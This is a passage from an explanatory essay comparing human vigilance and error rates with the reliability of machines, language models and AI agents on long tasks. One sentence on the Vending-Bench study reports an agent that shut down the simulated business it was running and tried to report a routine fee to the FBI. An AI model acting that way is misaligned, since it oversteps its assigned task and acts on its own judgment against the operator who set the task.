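The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher d' means the watcher separates signals from non-signals better, and a positive c means the watcher leans towards not reporting a signal.

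Suppose a watcher detects 85 per cent of signals at the start of a watch and about 70 per cent at the end. The false alarms show which explanation of the decline fits.

| | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| End, if the watcher has mostly become more reluctant | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 |
| End, if only sensitivity has fallen | 70% | 13% | 1.65 | 0.30 |
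| End, if the watcher looks away a fifth of the time | 68% | 4% | 2.22 | 0.64 |

In the second row, d' has hardly changed and c has more than doubled, so the watcher can still tell signals from non-signals almost as well as before but requires more evidence before reporting one. The last row shows a weakness of the method. This watcher sees and decides exactly as before whenever she is looking, but the formulas give her a lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion.

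Psychologists have argued for over sixty years about why performance declines during a watch. Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute to 1963, when Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and her colleague Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. A later review by See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions from the 1980s and early 1990s. The average effect size was 0.71, conventionally between medium and large.

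Thomson and colleagues then questioned how researchers had calculated that loss of sensitivity. People make almost no false alarms in most vigilance tests, so when they become more cautious, their hits fall but their false alarms barely can. The formulas then give a lower d' even if sensitivity hasn't changed. To avoid this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals and mixed in occasional words for other animals, which led to more false alarms. When the analysis included only the targets and these similar words, participants became more cautious over time but no less sensitive. Klein and Feltmate accept that the problem is real but don't think it justifies rejecting sensitivity loss in every kind of vigilance test.

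Newer studies vary the strength of the signal and estimate caution, sensitivity and lapses separately. McCarley and Yamani first found changes in all three, but in later studies with the same approach, cited by Hemmerich and colleagues, only caution and lapses reliably accounted for the decline. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite a 2026 paper by McCarley and colleagues whose title lists changes in bias, lapses and guessing, "but not sensitivity". The recent evidence suggests that people usually keep their ability to recognise a signal but report it less readily and sometimes stop attending.

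Greater caution about reporting signals can be sensible. According to Teichner, experimenters usually gave participants a short practice session in which signals came much more often than in the test. Someone who expects frequent signals should become more cautious on discovering that they are rare. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies that supports this account, in which participants overestimated the number of signals at first, then reduced their reports towards the true rate.

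### Why people stop watching

Supporters of depletion theories argue that watching is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource faster than a person can restore it. In their favour, performance often falls further when signals are harder to distinguish, and sleep deprivation makes the decline worse. The resource itself has been harder to identify. Some researchers propose the glucose available to active neurons, with a reserve that the brain uses when the task seems worth the effort, but nobody has established that either causes the decline.

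Other psychologists think that the task demands too little. A bored watcher's attention drifts, and people sometimes do better when researchers make the task more varied or give them a second one. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (2025), Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues tested this idea with 310 students. For ten minutes, the students pressed a key for every digit except 3, which appeared about 5 per cent of the time, and answered 15 questions about where their attention was. Between the first third of the task and the last, a combined measure of accuracy fell by about 7 per cent and ratings of mind wandering rose by about 26 per cent. Students whose mind wandering increased more also tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of −0.48. The correlation doesn't show which came first, since a student who notices several mistakes may give up and start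 thinking about something else.

On a third account, people's mental resources stay constant, but they gradually lose control over where they direct them. Mind wandering is the default state, and the control needed to keep it in check weakens during the watch. Hemmerich and colleagues report a small correlation between declining detection and declining control, but also a study in which control didn't decline. A related explanation treats the decline as a choice, though usually an unconscious one. The watcher weighs continuing against thinking about something else, which looks better after half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Rewards improve performance, but in one study the improvement was brief.

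In the experiment with the 310 students, Schwartzman and colleagues asked participants afterwards how motivated they had been. The more motivated students showed a smaller rise in mind wandering and steadier response times, but no reliably smaller loss of accuracy. Lupiáñez and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that increasing motivation and interest reduces the decline in performance. It is weaker evidence for this than they suggest, because the experiment did not increase anyone's motivation.

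The explanations are also compatible with one another. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had 123 participants detect targets during a simulated driving task lasting about 12 minutes. Performance changed differently on different measures and depended on how quickly the targets appeared. Rann and Almor concluded that overload, boredom and the pull of alternatives all contribute. Lupiáñez and colleagues also see no single theory that explains the whole pattern.

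These explanations imply different reasons for a machine's advantage. If monitoring drains a mental resource, the machine has more stamina. If people's attention drifts because they have other things to think about, the advantage comes partly from the machine's narrowness, as a smoke detector has nothing else to do. Mind wandering can make people worse at monitoring, but Lupiáñez and colleagues note that it may also help them consolidate memories and think creatively.

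Research on animals is another reason not to treat endurance as a sign of intelligence. Klein and Feltmate describe jumping spiders whose responses decline over time much as people's do, and a follow-up study in which caffeine reduced the decline. Dolphins kept detecting a target tone for at least 120 hours without a break. They probably outlast people because they can sleep with one half of the brain at a time.

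### What a machine does with rare targets

None of these explanations applies to a fixed detector, such as an image classifier after training. Its hit and false-alarm rates will be the same in the twentieth hour as in the first, as long as the hardware works and the kind of images it receives doesn't change.

But conditions can change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner, snow covers the road markings, or dirt builds up on a lens. A person would probably notice that the pictures looked different, whereas a simple classifier computes a score as usual. Its accuracy can therefore fall for months without anyone noticing, unless someone keeps checking its results.

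A detector's mistakes are also more alike than those of different people. If two people each find 85 per cent of faults, and their misses are independent, together they find almost 98 per cent. A detector that finds 85 per cent will still find 85 per cent if it is run twice on the same images, because it misses the same faults both times. Identical copies installed in a hundred factories will all miss the same kinds of fault. People also miss some of the same faults as each other, so a second person adds less than this calculation suggests, but usually adds something.

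Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when targets are rare enough. Suppose one item in 1,000 is a target, and a machine detects 99 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. Among 100,000 items there are 100 targets, and the machine finds 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 other items. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are therefore real. If one item in 100 were a target, half of the same machine's alarms would be real.

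Engineers can make the machine stricter, as human watchers make themselves stricter. In the simple model above, reducing false alarms from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent lowers the hit rate from 99 to about 94 per cent. Nearly half the alarms are then real, but the machine misses six targets instead of one in every 100,000 items. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a miss would do and how much work it takes to check an alarm. At an airport checkpoint, for example, staff can open a bag in a few minutes, but a missed bomb could kill everyone on a plane.

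A person who notices that targets have become rarer may adjust without being told to, while a fixed detector keeps its threshold until someone changes it. Someone also has to check the detector's alarms, so using a machine may only move the problem of human attention from watching for targets to checking alarms.

### Mammography and driverless cars

Cancers are rare in breast screening, which detects about five or six per thousand women. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read every examination. In the AI-supported group, an AI system first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the examinations that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10.

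Radiologists in the AI-supported group found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. False positives were about equally common, at 1.5 and 1.4 per cent. Finding more cancers is not always better, since some tumours would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. In the results *The Lancet* published in January 2026, there were 1.55 per thousand women with AI support and 1.76 without it. This difference could easily be due to chance. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was no worse, within a margin set in advance, but not that it prevented interval cancers.

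The trial covered one country, one AI product and mostly experienced radiologists, and it can't yet show whether fewer women die. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial didn't compare people with a machine working alone. It also doesn't show that the machine helped by not getting tired. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity to cancer did not decline with time. The AI system may have helped mainly by showing radiologists which images needed a second reader and where to look.

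Inattention is a more obvious problem on the road, where Hemmerich and colleagues attribute almost a third of fatal accidents to it. In a 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues at the driverless-taxi company Waymo compared human crash rates with those of its cars over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They estimated the human rates from police reports and mileage data, matched to the same areas and types of road. The driverless cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. By September 2025 the company had counted 127 million driverless miles and reported about 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than its human benchmark.

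Waymo's own employees did the analysis, although manufacturers have to report the underlying crashes to a federal regulator. The human benchmark includes drivers who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a car's doing better than this average doesn't show that it would do better than a sober driver who is paying attention. The cars operated only in areas the company had chosen, mostly with mild weather, and remote staff could advise them in confusing situations. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. American drivers are involved in a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so even 127 million miles would produce only one or two at the human rate.

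The gap in serious injuries is nevertheless so large that these objections probably account for only part of it. It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from sustained attention, because the cars also have sensors facing in every direction, cannot be impaired by alcohol and are programmed to keep to the speed limit. But the cars' failures can be more uniform than those of human drivers, since every car with the same faulty software could make the same mistake. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas.

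### What a vigilance test for a language model would measure

Language models also have an operation called attention, but they do not have to sustain it over time as a person keeping watch does. A language model does nothing between calls. If the contents of its context window and its settings are the same, it will assign the same probabilities to the next token after a two-hour pause as after a two-second one.

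Direct vigilance tests of language models are scarce, and none has become standard. A researcher could adapt Mackworth's clock by sending the model 7,200 pointer positions as text and asking it to report each double jump. The result would depend heavily on how the researcher sent the positions. If each call contained only the instructions and the last few positions, the model would have the same chance of catching a given jump in the last minute as in the first. The test would then measure little beyond the model's accuracy on a very short task.

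If the program left the whole log in the context window, the window would hold thousands of nearly identical entries. Wang and Sun found that similar earlier entries made it harder for models to report the latest one, so detection might well fall as the log grew. A graph of the results could look like Mackworth's, but the decline would depend on the amount of text rather than the time elapsed, so sending all the positions in ten minutes would produce the same curve. Emptying the window would restore performance immediately, much as the half-hour break did for Mackworth's participants. The researcher would also need to count false alarms, because a model that has answered "no" ninety-nine times in a row may become more likely to answer "no" again, which would change c but not d'.

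### Running for days and staying on task for days

A server can run for months, and an agent on it can call a language model the whole time. But the agent may stop doing its job long before the server stops. Suppose a company asks an agent to check a supplier's prices every hour for a week and report any below a certain level. On Monday evening the supplier's website starts asking for a login. The agent stops checking prices to investigate, reads about login systems, and by Wednesday is still working without a pause, but on a long report about the website's security.

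Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs studied this kind of failure in *Vending-Bench* (2025), where agents ran a simulated vending-machine business over a long period, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Even the best models had some runs that failed badly, for instance because the agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order and then never went back to running the business. In one run an agent decided to close the business, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI. The breakdowns did not clearly coincide with the context window filling up, so lack of space was probably not the main cause. The models tested date from early 2025, and newer ones can stay on task much longer, so the failure rates are out of date. Long tasks also give small errors time to accumulate, even when the agent keeps pursuing its goal.

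Developers can reduce the problem by having the surrounding program restate the goal at intervals or start each stage with an empty context window and a short summary. A summary that leaves out the original goal would make the problem worse. These measures resemble the breaks and interruptions that helped Mackworth's participants.

Organisations that need a continuous watch have long used shifts. If a half-hour break restores a watcher completely, as it did in Mackworth's experiment, two people taking turns could perform close to their initial level for several hours, and more pairs could cover the rest of the day. A machine would still be much cheaper, since it needs neither a partner nor a replacement at night. But comparing it with one person watching alone for two hours exaggerates how much better it performs than people working in shifts.

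## Repeating a procedure without error

Even a rested, attentive clerk will sometimes type 4,517 instead of 4,571. Shifts and breaks do not prevent such slips, and Fitts and colleagues were confident in 1951 that machines make fewer of them. The size of the machine's advantage depends on the kind of machine and on how often people slip, which varies a great deal even within routine work.

### How often people slip in routine work

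Engineers began estimating human error rates because they needed them to calculate the risk of accidents at nuclear power stations. The best-known collection of these estimates is a handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983. They estimated that an operator misreads a short digital display about once in 1,000 readings and a dial with a pointer about 3 times in 1,000. They also estimated that an operator following a long written procedure omits any given step about 3 times in 1,000 when ticking off each step, and about 10 times in 1,000 when not. The rate is about 50 in 1,000 for an operator who ignores the written procedure.

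Many of these figures are expert judgements rather than counts, and Swain and Guttmann gave most of them an uncertainty of a factor of three or more in either direction. The British ergonomist Jeremy Williams published a simpler method in 1986. It starts from 4 errors in 10,000 for a completely familiar, well-designed and highly practised task, and from 2 in 100 for a quick routine task that needs little skill. The second rate is fifty times the first, though most people would call both tasks routine.

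Data entry gives firmer numbers, because researchers can compare what people typed with the original forms. Maryam Garza and colleagues pooled error rates from published studies of data processing in clinical research. Staff who typed each value once got about 29 fields in 10,000 wrong. Typing everything twice and comparing the two versions cut this to about 14. Staff who first had to find the information in a patient's medical record got about 657 wrong, so deciding what to enter caused far more errors than typing it.

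Checking one's own work by eye helps little. In an experiment Kimberly Barchard and Larry Pace reported in 2011, 195 students entered data and either checked it visually, entered it twice, or did not check it. Students who checked visually left about thirty times as many errors as those who entered everything twice, and did not do significantly better than those who did not check.

### Exact repetition and correct results

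Robot engineers measure repetition and correctness separately. Under the international standard ISO 9283, a tester sends a robot arm to the same position thirty times and calculates the average of the points it reached. The arm's accuracy is the distance between that average and the position the tester asked for. Its repeatability describes the scatter around the average:

repeatability = mean distance from the average point + 3 standard deviations of that distance

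Small industrial arms typically have a repeatability of a few hundredths of a millimetre, which no person could match over a working day. Their accuracy is often ten or more times worse unless someone calibrates them. The lower accuracy does not matter if a worker first guides the arm to the right spot, because the arm then only has to return there. But if the coordinates come from a drawing, an arm that is consistently one millimetre off will drill every hole in the wrong place.

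Software bugs and design faults in processors behave in the same way. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor became notorious for a flaw in its division circuit. When dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, it returned 1.33374 instead of the correct 1.33382. Every affected chip made this mistake every time, so repeating the calculation on a second one would not have revealed the error.

Other faults occur only in individual processors. In 2021, engineers at Facebook described a processor that computed the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156. A program for unpacking compressed files used such calculations to work out file sizes, so it treated some files as empty and did not write them. Those files were lost without an error message. Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported the same year that they were finding a few such cores per several thousand machines. Engineers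 at Alibaba later tested more than a million processors and found that about 361 per million silently miscalculated.

Memory error correction doesn't catch a processor's wrong result, because the memory stores whatever number it receives. Running the calculation on a second, working processor and comparing the results catches the fault, much as double entry catches typing errors. This would not have caught the Pentium flaw if the second processor was another Pentium with the same flaw. Redundancy works when the copies fail independently, which also matters for language models.

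Silent miscalculation is mainly a concern for companies with very many machines. A healthy processor carries out billions of operations a second, and most users never encounter a wrong sum. Conventional software therefore repeats a fully written-out procedure much more reliably than people do, and the remaining risk is mostly that the instructions are wrong.

### The arithmetic of long procedures

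A small error rate per step can still make a long procedure almost certain to fail. Suppose a system carries out each step correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and any single error spoils the result. It completes two steps with probability p × p, and t steps with probability pᵗ. To find the length t that it completes with a chosen probability s, set pᵗ = s and take logarithms of both sides:

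t × ln(p) = ln(s), so t = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Length completed half the time | Length completed 80% of the time | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps | practically none |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 90% |

On these assumptions, the clinical staff who mistyped 29 of every 10,000 fields would have an even chance of typing about 239 fields without a mistake.

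Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this kind of reasoning in a 2023 talk to argue that models which generate text one token at a time are doomed. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. When p is close to 1, the longest procedure a model can complete at least half the time has roughly 0.69 / (1 − p) steps, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes that limit ten times longer. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent, which looks small on a test of single questions, raises the limit from 69 steps to 693.

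All of this assumes that errors are final. If a system with 99 per cent accuracy per step notices and repairs half of its errors, it has an even chance of completing about 138 steps instead of 69. Language models sometimes recover from their errors. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares "thinking" models, which generate intermediate working before they answer, with ordinary ones. On tests that reward step-by-step computation, the thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often. But they recovered in only 23 per cent of cases on one set of visual puzzles, and on a logic test the ordinary models recovered more often.

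### Models that already have the plan

Sinha and colleagues tested whether language models can carry out a long procedure when they are given both the plan and the knowledge it requires. This design rules out a common explanation for failure on long tasks, that the model could not work out what to do. The knowledge was a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. The plan was one or more of these words in every turn, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after these two words is 57.

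The researchers first gave seven models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, one word per turn and asked for the answer without intermediate working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make an error within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95.5 per cent per turn would produce that result, but the model started well above that level, so its accuracy must have fallen.

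The models could look up numbers or add them almost perfectly over many turns when each task was tested alone. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and the task was harder still when they also had to look the numbers up. The larger models stayed accurate for longer, although the task required no additional knowledge that a larger network might have stored.

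Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell only because the context window was filling up. They replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled how many were wrong. With a flawless history, small models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, while very large ones stayed nearly perfect. As the share of planted errors rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even for the very large models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. A model is trained to continue text in the most likely way, so a history full of wrong totals may make it more likely to produce another.

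Thinking versions of the Qwen3 models did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards for correct answers made these models less inclined to continue a pattern. A simpler possible explanation they mention is that the program removed the working from earlier turns, and the models' new working didn't refer back to the old answers. Deleting old turns helped ordinary models too, but this only works when the task does not need those turns. Telling models to check their previous total gave mixed results, because the checking used up the context window and introduced new mistakes.

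Sinha and colleagues contrast this decline with the way people usually get better at a task with practice. People do improve when they are learning a skill, but the vigilance experiments show that they also get worse at dull tasks within half an hour. Nobody ran the running-sum task on people, so the results don't show whose accuracy would fall faster.

The researchers then put all the words in a single turn and looked for the largest number of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Without intermediate working, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters failed beyond six words. The leading models of mid-2025 differed greatly in how many they could add up when they used intermediate working.

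| Model | Words added correctly at least 80% of the time | Implied errors per step, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | about 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | about 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | about 1 in 540 |

GPT-5's implied error rate is lower than the rates for clerks typing single fields, and most people would find adding 2,176 numbers in one sitting much harder than typing. A language model had therefore probably overtaken an unaided person at this kind of work by August 2025. A conventional program of a few lines, however, adds the same numbers without any errors. Sinha and colleagues tested the leading models on only 20 to 50 examples each, and they warn that doing well on such a simple task is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world.

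### The "illusion of thinking" dispute

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) had interpreted similar failures as evidence about reasoning itself. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they tested thinking models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length.

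Ordinary models did as well as thinking models on the easiest puzzles, thinking models did better on medium ones, and neither kind solved any of the hardest. As the puzzles grew, the thinking models wrote out more intermediate steps until they neared the point where they failed every puzzle. They then wrote fewer, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed problem-solving abilities that carry over to harder cases.

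Counting moves instead of disks helps explain a collapse of this kind. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per move would solve the five-disk puzzle (31 moves) 73 per cent of the time, the seven-disk puzzle (127 moves) 28 per cent of the time, and the nine-disk puzzle (511 moves) less than 1 per cent of the time. Its success rate falls sharply as disks are added, even though its accuracy per move stays the same. Constant accuracy does not, however, explain why the models did less intermediate working on the larger puzzles.

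Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiment. Lawsen credited the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply's most damaging point concerns the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be together. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the Apple team counted the models' answers in those cases as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which repeated parts of the study, makes the same criticism.

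Lawsen's case on the Tower of Hanoi is weaker. He argues that models stop early because the full answer would be too long, and cites an output that stops partway with a remark to that effect. But by his own calculation, the 64,000-token limit left room for 12 or 13 disks, and most models failed before nine. He therefore suggests that the models misjudged how much room they had. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a rerun with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models in which no output was cut short, so length limits are unlikely to be the main cause of failure.

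Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though he admits that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The method also appears in many programming textbooks, so the models may have been recalling it. Still, a model that can write the program knows the procedure in some useful sense, even if it cannot write out 32,767 moves without a slip. A person in the same position would probably write the program too. The puzzles are therefore good evidence that the models of early 2025 executed long procedures unreliably, but much weaker evidence about whether they could reason.

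### A million steps by vote

If each step is fairly reliable, engineers can make the whole procedure more reliable by adding redundancy, as they do with computer memory. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* for a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, uses a fresh model call for each move and includes only the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which MAKER passes to the next call. Since no call contains a history, the model has no earlier mistakes to imitate.

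For each move, the program collects several answers as votes and accepts the first answer to lead every other by k votes. It discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format instead of trying to repair it. In the early rounds of voting, replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Apparently, when a model uses several hundred words to move one disk, its reasoning has usually gone wrong.

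The effect of the voting rule is easy to calculate if only one wrong answer competes with the right one. Suppose the right answer wins a vote after collecting w + k votes against w. The probability of that particular sequence of votes is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Swapping right and wrong gives an equally long sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first probability is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times the second, whatever w is. The odds of accepting the right answer are therefore (p / (1 − p))ᵏ to 1, and over s steps:

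P(no errors) = [1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

With p = 0.99, the odds of accepting the right answer at k = 3 are 99³, or about 970,000 to 1. Over 1,048,575 moves, the program would still accept slightly more than one wrong answer on average, and the chance of a perfect run is only 34 per cent. At k = 4 the odds rise to about 96 million to 1 and the chance of a perfect run to 99 per cent. Without voting, that chance would be 0.99 to the power of 1,048,575, which is effectively zero. The required lead grows slowly with the length of the procedure, because at this accuracy each vote added to the lead allows a procedure about 99 times as long at the same risk.

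Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive model that does not write out long reasoning before it answers. They set k to 3, which was enough because the model's error rate was well below 1 per cent. The system completed all the moves without an error, using more than three million model calls. Most moves needed three votes, but one needed 18 rounds.

The experiment depended on conditions that many tasks do not meet. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step. They concede that one could write a program for the puzzle. A short program can move all the disks except the largest out of the way, move the largest, and then move the others on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack. It makes the million moves without error in a few seconds. Meyerson and colleagues were interested in tasks for which nobody can write such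 a program, but for those tasks it is also hardest to define the steps and to tell whether two answers agree.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, so that a model that is wrong once will probably be right on the next attempt. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than expected by chance. Discarding malformed replies reduced these cases but did not eliminate them. Sinha and colleagues had found that majority voting barely helped on their running-sum task. Their result may have been so different because earlier turns remained in the context window, exposing every vote to the same misleading history.

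### Steps on which voting makes things worse

A follow-up with newer models, *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), showed how much voting depends on errors being independent. It applied one-step calls and voting to Apple's Checkers Jumping puzzle, in which n red and n blue pieces on a line have to swap sides. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so 13 pieces of each colour need only 195. As before, the models received an explicit strategy.

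On the Tower of Hanoi, errors were rare and spread fairly evenly over the moves, which is why voting worked. In Checkers Jumping, models made almost no errors on most moves but failed more than half the time on a few, often simply because they wrote the wrong number of letters. A typical position contains a long row of identical letters standing for red pieces. When another red piece joined the row, o4-mini wrote one letter too few, while GPT-5.2 tended to write one too many.

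Voting lowers accuracy on such a move. If the model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer the rest of the time, the formula gives the right answer a 23 per cent chance of winning at k = 3 and less than 2 per cent at k = 10. With 11 pieces per side, voting raised o4-mini's success rate from 14 to 76 per cent, but with 13 pieces the rate was zero with or without voting.

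Pushkin and Abbé improved on this by letting the model look ahead. When single-step answers disagree, their program prompts the model for the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, then combines the votes, excluding predictions that contradict moves already made. GPT-5.2 got the hardest move of one puzzle right only half the time when it started from that move, but every time when it started two moves earlier. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 pieces per side 76 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.2 solved the one with 17 per side 80 per cent of the time.

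A single run by o4-mini with 13 pieces used about 7 million tokens, or roughly 36,000 per move. The experiment ran GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting and did not allow any model to use tools, so it is weak evidence of what a current agent with a programming environment could do. Different models failed on largely different moves, which suggests that combining their votes could correct errors with fewer tokens, since those votes should be more independent than repeated votes from one model.

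### Time horizons and the constant failure rate

Practical tasks rarely come with a numbered list of steps, so METR, a research organisation in California that tests AI agents, measures their length in human working time. Its researchers ask skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. They then run an agent on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. It doesn't measure how long the agent works, which may be only a few minutes on a task that takes a person eight hours.

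METR's first report, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. It gave horizons of 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March reduced recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

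An agent that succeeds half the time is useful where a failed attempt costs little and someone can check the result. For most routine work, 80 per cent would be closer to the minimum, and METR publishes that horizon too. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute of human time, the two would stand in a fixed ratio:

80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this constant-rate model in 2025 as a simple description of METR's early data. It is the same formula, pᵗ, with t counted in minutes instead of steps. The figures METR published as each model came out, before the January 2026 revision, all fall below the predicted ratio.

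| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 162 minutes | 32 minutes | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

If Claude Opus 4.5 had a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes, more than three times what METR found. The ratio for any one model is uncertain because METR's estimates are uncertain. Its 95% range for this model's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over twenty. But if failure rates were constant, it would be surprising for the 80% horizons of all four models to fall short of the prediction.

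One likely reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. Suppose that an agent's success rate halves with every 30 minutes a task would take a human on half of all tasks, and with every ten hours on the other half. Each kind of task has a constant failure rate, but overall success falls to 80 per cent at about 20 minutes and to 50 per cent only at about 97, a ratio of 0.21. This is because the short tasks already include many that the agent is bad at, while most of its successes on long tasks come from the kind it is good at. Similarly, a model nearly always fails on a few moves in Checkers Jumping, so its average error rate is a poor guide to which runs will succeed. The ability to recover also matters, since an agent that can test its own code may repair an error that would be final in another task.

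Newer measurements outside METR's tasks also show success rates falling as tasks get longer. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents that operate ordinary computer programs through the screen. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20 to 24 per cent of tasks under 45 minutes, and no model completed more than 10 per cent of those lasting 137 to 163 minutes. Both models earned about 49 per cent of the available marks when the researchers gave credit for partial progress. They did much of the work correctly but failed to finish, which is common in long procedures and a problem for an employer who needs the finished work.

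Payroll would require a success rate well above 80%. Extending a METR-style curve through the 50% and 80% horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. This figure is not a reliable estimate, because it lies far outside the range that the two values can support. It does show that a 50% horizon of many hours does not establish that an agent can do even a short task 99 times out of 100.

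## What general intelligence means and where these abilities enter it

A payroll program repeats one procedure almost without error but can do nothing else, while an AI agent can attempt thousands of different tasks but fails unpredictably at some short ones. Researchers define general intelligence in several ways, and whether the payroll program's reliability counts towards it depends on the definition. Aguilera Briones (2026) compared the main families of definitions in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* and found that the same system could qualify as AGI under one definition and fail under others, because they measure different things.

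A definition of general intelligence may include memory, sustained attention or reliable repetition as a part, so that a system without that ability is less general whatever else it can do. Under another definition, the ability may be only a means, and matter only as far as it helps the system achieve what the definition measures. If the ability is neither a part nor a means, it is irrelevant under that definition.

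### Achieving goals in many environments

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, and μ is an environment, meaning any computable process that sends the agent observations and rewards and responds to its actions. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 30-bit program has a weight of about a billionth. A chess program scores low because it earns rewards in only one environment, which is fairly complex and so has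 little weight.

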